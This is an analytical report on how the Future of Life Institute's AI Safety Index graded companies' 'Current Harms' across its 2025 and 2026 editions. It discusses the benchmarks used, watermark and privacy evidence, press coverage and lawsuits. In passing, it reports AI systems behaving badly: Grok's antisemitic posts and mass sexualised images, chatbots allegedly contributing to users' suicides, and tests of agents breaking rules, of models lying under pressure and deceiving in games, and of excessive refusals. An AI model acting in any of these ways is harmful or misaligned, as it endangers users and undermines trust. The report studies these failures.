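The two editions are consistent on watermarks. FLI found no public information in either year about whether Zhipu used them. In 2024 it also had Zhipu's own statement, but it did not ask for one in 2025. FLI never verified the 2024 statement, so Zhipu may or may not have been watermarking its output in either year.

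The entries on user data do conflict. Zhipu may have changed its policy, its 2024 answer may have been wrong, or the 2025 entry may be wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives no source for the "Yes" and does not mention the earlier answer. Repeating two questions from the 2024 survey would have done much to settle both points. Nothing in the sheets shows that Zhipu changed its practice between the two years, though the evidence came from a different source.

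Much of Zhipu's 2024 grade relied on self-reporting. FLI used the company's survey answers for four of the five indicators on company practices (carbon offsets, watermarks, privacy and data crawling). By 2025 FLI had dropped two of these indicators and no longer used Zhipu's answers for the other two. Zhipu's grade fell even though its only test result in either year, on TrustLLM, improved from last of six to a tie for first.

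One change in practice, at Zhipu, may have been real. In 2024 FLI listed only a small Zhipu model, GLM-4 9B, as having public weights. In 2025 it reported that Zhipu had released the weights of its frontier model, a 32-billion-parameter version of GLM-4, and the panel criticised this. But the survey FLI sent out in May 2025 named GLM-4 Plus as Zhipu's frontier model, and FLI never listed that model's weights as public. If the survey was right, Zhipu had not released its frontier model's weights, and this change was also smaller than it looks.

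### The other four companies

Meta's AIR-Bench score increased by 0.10, which partly supports its higher grade. Meta also gained credit for watermarks that were not new. In 2025, FLI credited it with invisible watermarks in images, citing a Meta announcement from February 2024, three months before FLI began collecting evidence for the first edition. In that edition, FLI had looked at a different Meta product, Llama 3.1, and recorded that it did not watermark its output.

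xAI's rise is harder to justify. In 2024 it had no results on AIR-Bench or either attack test. In 2025 it had the lowest scores on both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, still had no watermarks that FLI could find and still trained on users' chats. The main change in its favour, apart from a middling result in the agent challenge, was the removal of carbon offsets. The 2024 panel had called xAI's use of gas turbines to power its data centre particularly concerning. Whatever the merits of that criticism, dropping it did not make Grok safer to use.

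Anthropic's and Google's grades stayed the same, although Anthropic's AIR-Bench score fell by 0.11 and Google's by 0.08. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 69% of requests involving system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks, compared with 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other evidence may have offset these declines, including Anthropic's strong results on HELM Safety and in the agent challenge. An unchanged grade is no better than a changed one as a guide to whether a company's models became safer.

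## How the grades were received, and what later editions changed

The Current Harms grades drew little attention in July 2025 because FLI and the press concentrated on existential safety. By July 2026, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a B to a C and xAI's from a D+ to an F, while Zhipu's had risen from a D to a C-. FLI had also begun to give reviewers a new kind of evidence, including lawsuits over the suicides of chatbot users.

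### Press coverage in July 2025

FLI's press release mentions Current Harms only once, in a list of the six domains. Hardin instead stressed the reviewers' view that no company had a robust strategy for controlling the systems it was building. FLI's newsletter from that month, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, lists seven takeaways, none of them about Current Harms, and coverage in The Guardian, The Economist, TIME, Semafor and Bloomberg.

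News stories had a similar focus. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that even the best-prepared companies had worrying gaps in their plans. City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence* led with the fact that no company scored above a D in Existential Safety.

This emphasis is a little odd given the Index's stated purpose. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in a news article copied on Longterm Wiki that FLI wanted people to see which companies were "also walking the walk". Current Harms fits that aim well because it mostly covers how released models behave.

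The domain also mattered to the press release's headline that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. Hardin credited OpenAI's transparency, whistleblower policy and survey answers. But if OpenAI's Current Harms score had stayed at its 2024 level, its overall lead over Google would have been about 0.11 points instead of 0.33.

### Company replies and outside criticism

After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply: "Legacy media lies." The American Bazaar also quoted OpenAI as saying it shared its safety frameworks and evaluations and "rigorously" tested its models. None of these replies addressed the Current Harms grades.

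Mistral, a French developer that FLI added to the Index in July 2026, argued more specifically in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises open models. It said that businesses can build their own safety controls into these models, and that openness is a check on the power of a few companies. In its grading sheets, FLI still treats the freedom to modify models as a risk, because users can also remove safeguards.

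In the edition where Mistral received an F in Current Harms, its model came last of eight on all four benchmarks. It refused only 40% of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench, compared with 94% for Zhipu's open model. Open weights don't explain Mistral's grade, since Zhipu also released its flagship's weights and received a C-, while Meta received a D- after it had stopped releasing its flagship's weights.

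Axios also noted that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. FLI replies that its reviewers have no conflicts of interest, though it accepts that their backgrounds matter. This criticism has less force for Current Harms than for Existential Safety, because outsiders run the benchmarks. Tegmark said the growing number of companies that answer FLI's survey "shows that they care". That is weak evidence, because answering the survey is itself an indicator in the Information Sharing domain.

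eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and recommends the Index for comparing companies' governance rather than their products. That is fair for the overall scores. Current Harms comes closer to a product test, although company practices count there too.

### What soon dated the grades

On 8 July 2025, a day before the reviewers' deadline, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. FLI had stopped collecting evidence two weeks earlier, so the grading sheets did not cover this. The benchmarks would probably not have detected such a failure either, because they test a model's answers to fixed prompts, not how a company runs its chatbot in public.

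Anthropic had stood out on privacy because it did not train on users' conversations by default. In August, it began to train on conversations from its Free, Pro and Max accounts unless users opted out. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute listed all eight companies as training on users' data by default and named Anthropic's change as one reason for the company's lower score.

China's labelling standard for AI-generated content took effect in September. It requires visible labels on content that might mislead people, and metadata in every file. FLI then changed its watermark entries for Zhipu and DeepSeek from "None found" to "Yes", and reviewers praised the Chinese companies for complying.

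This was more generous than FLI's treatment of OpenAI, which also puts metadata in its images but is recorded as "No watermarking". FLI inferred the "Yes" from the law and cited no check of either Chinese company's products. The standard also makes hidden marks in the content itself optional. A separate Chinese regulation requires built-in marks, so the "Yes" may still be right.

### The grades in three editions

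| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.8) | C+ (2.43) | B- |
| OpenAI | B (3.0) | C- (1.77) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.5) | C (2.10) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.65) | D+ (1.33) | D- |
| xAI | D+ (1.5) | F (0.57) | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D (1.0) | D (1.00) | C- |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | D- |

The 2026 report gives only letters for each domain. Alibaba Cloud joined in December 2025 with a D+ and rose to a C-.

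The Future of Life Institute's current overall grades are C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D- for Zhipu and Alibaba, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### December 2025: new tests and lower grades

FLI dropped the agent challenge and Cisco's jailbreak test because it had no way to repeat them on new models. It replaced them with a single indicator that combines six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group:

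- Agent Red Teaming: whether attackers can make an agent break its rules.
- Virology Capabilities Test: whether a model refuses dangerous expert-level questions about viruses.
- Humanity's Last Exam: how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on 2,500 academic questions.
- MASK: whether a model lies under pressure.
- Machiavelli: how much a model deceives others in text-based games.
- TextQuests: how much needless harm a model does in text adventures.

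A lower score is better on all six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 38.8, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the worst, 71.3. These averages need careful interpretation because they give overconfidence on exam questions the same weight as help with dangerous virology.

The mean Current Harms score of the original seven companies fell from 1.90 in July to 1.55 in December. A change of graders may explain part of the fall. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required at least three graders per domain for the December edition, and the December scores are consistent with three or six graders, whereas the July scores most likely came from two. FLI also rewrote the grading scale again, adding resistance to attack to the standard for each grade from A to D.

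OpenAI's score fell the most, by 1.23 points, even though its test results had mostly stayed the same or improved. GPT-5 matched o3's score of 0.98 on HELM Safety and refused 93% of AIR-Bench's requests, up from 85%. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, linked the lower scores in the domain to "recent horrific incidents involving ChatGPT". Reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide, and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".

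None of the seven indicators covered such incidents, so harm to users' mental health seems to have affected the grades before FLI included it in the evidence for this domain. Reviewers had reason to consider deaths they knew about, but readers cannot check which cases affected the grades or by how much.

The press also raised this theme. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, called the Existential Safety grades perhaps the most glaring, but also reported Tegmark's view that teen suicides and other harms had made people realise that "this isn't the future we're talking about".

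xAI's fall had firmer support in the grading sheets. Grok 4 refused only 40% of AIR-Bench's requests, down from 51% for Grok 3 Beta, and it also did worse on HarmBench.

### July 2026: lawsuits and military work

FLI kept all seven indicators in July 2026 and added two. "Major Safety Incidents & Response" covers serious harm linked to a company's AI products and how the company reacted. "Military Use of AI" covers defence work and the safeguards on it.

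The evidence now formally included mental health. In the evidence on OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards. OpenAI told FLI that since GPT-5.3 it had run mental health evaluations before releasing models.

Two of the cases listed for Google also concern suicides. One involved a 14-year-old who had become dependent on a chatbot from Character.AI, a separate company with links to Google, and the parties settled it in 2026. In the other, a father alleges that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son to take his own life. Google says Gemini referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

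Such cases show harm that benchmarks miss, but they are hard to compare. A company with more users will probably face more lawsuits, and courts have not ruled on many of the allegations. FLI's entries for DeepSeek and Mistral also include cyberattacks on the companies themselves, which are weak evidence of whether the companies' models hurt anyone.

Reviewers explicitly weighed evidence on military work only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements", although FLI also described defence work at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The criticism included a reported link between Claude and a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic, which has neither confirmed nor denied involvement, still received the highest grade in the domain.

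FLI acknowledges that its evidence probably understates the harm from AI. It names psychosis, self-harm, effects on education and environmental damage among the problems that are hard to measure or compare.

### Test results in 2026: Zhipu's gap closes and Meta's opens

These are the Future of Life Institute's benchmark figures for the original seven companies. Lower is better only in the last column.

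| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Zhipu AI, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
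| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |

Zhipu, which had only one outside test result in July 2025, now had results on all four benchmarks. GLM 5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score of any model tested, which helps explain the rise to a C-. Its other results were less impressive, including a score of only 0.46 on XSTest. It may have scored low there because it refused too many harmless requests, and a tendency to refuse could also have raised its AIR-Bench score.

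FLI had also filled a gap in its evidence on Zhipu's privacy practices. From December 2025, it cited the company's policy for the claim that Zhipu trains on users' chats. It added that a Chinese government cybersecurity centre had found Zhipu's chatbot collected more information than users had authorised.

Like Zhipu in 2025, Meta was now graded without any benchmark results for its flagship, Muse Spark. It received a D-. The reviewers' published criticism concerned children's safety, including sexual-companion chatbots and a $375 million penalty after a New Mexico jury found that Meta had endangered children. That verdict covered Meta's platforms in general, so it is weak evidence of Muse Spark's safety or lack of it.

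xAI's F also seems to depend mainly on incidents. Grok 4.3 did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the benchmarks, but Google received a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over Grok's mass production of sexualised images. FLI cites researchers' estimate that Grok made about three million in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. Google also had watermarks, and FLI found none at xAI.

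### DeepSeek's grade and two errors in the data

DeepSeek's grade rose and then fell, but neither change matched its results on HarmBench and AIR-Bench, two of the main benchmarks. In December 2025 the grade rose from a D- to a D+, although R1 was still DeepSeek's flagship and scored the same on HarmBench (0.47) and slightly lower on AIR-Bench than in July 2025. The rise more likely came from the removal of Cisco's test, the new credit for watermarks, and different graders. In July 2026 the grade fell back to a D-, although V4 Pro scored much higher than R1 on both HarmBench (0.68) and AIR-Bench (0.78).

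Some of the 2026 figures are unreliable. Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be wrong, because its scores in the four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. Gemini's score of 0.00 on BBQ, HELM Safety's test of social bias, is far below what random guessing would achieve, which suggests a technical fault. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 excludes that score.

DeepSeek's BBQ score, by contrast, did count towards its average. V4 Pro scored 0.49 on BBQ, where R1 had scored 0.97, and averaged 0.80 overall. Without BBQ, it would average about 0.88, roughly level with Gemini. Other evidence still supports the D-. V4 Pro had the worst possible score on refusing dangerous virology questions, and DeepSeek had again released its flagship's weights without durable safeguards. Researchers had also found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users'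 chats.
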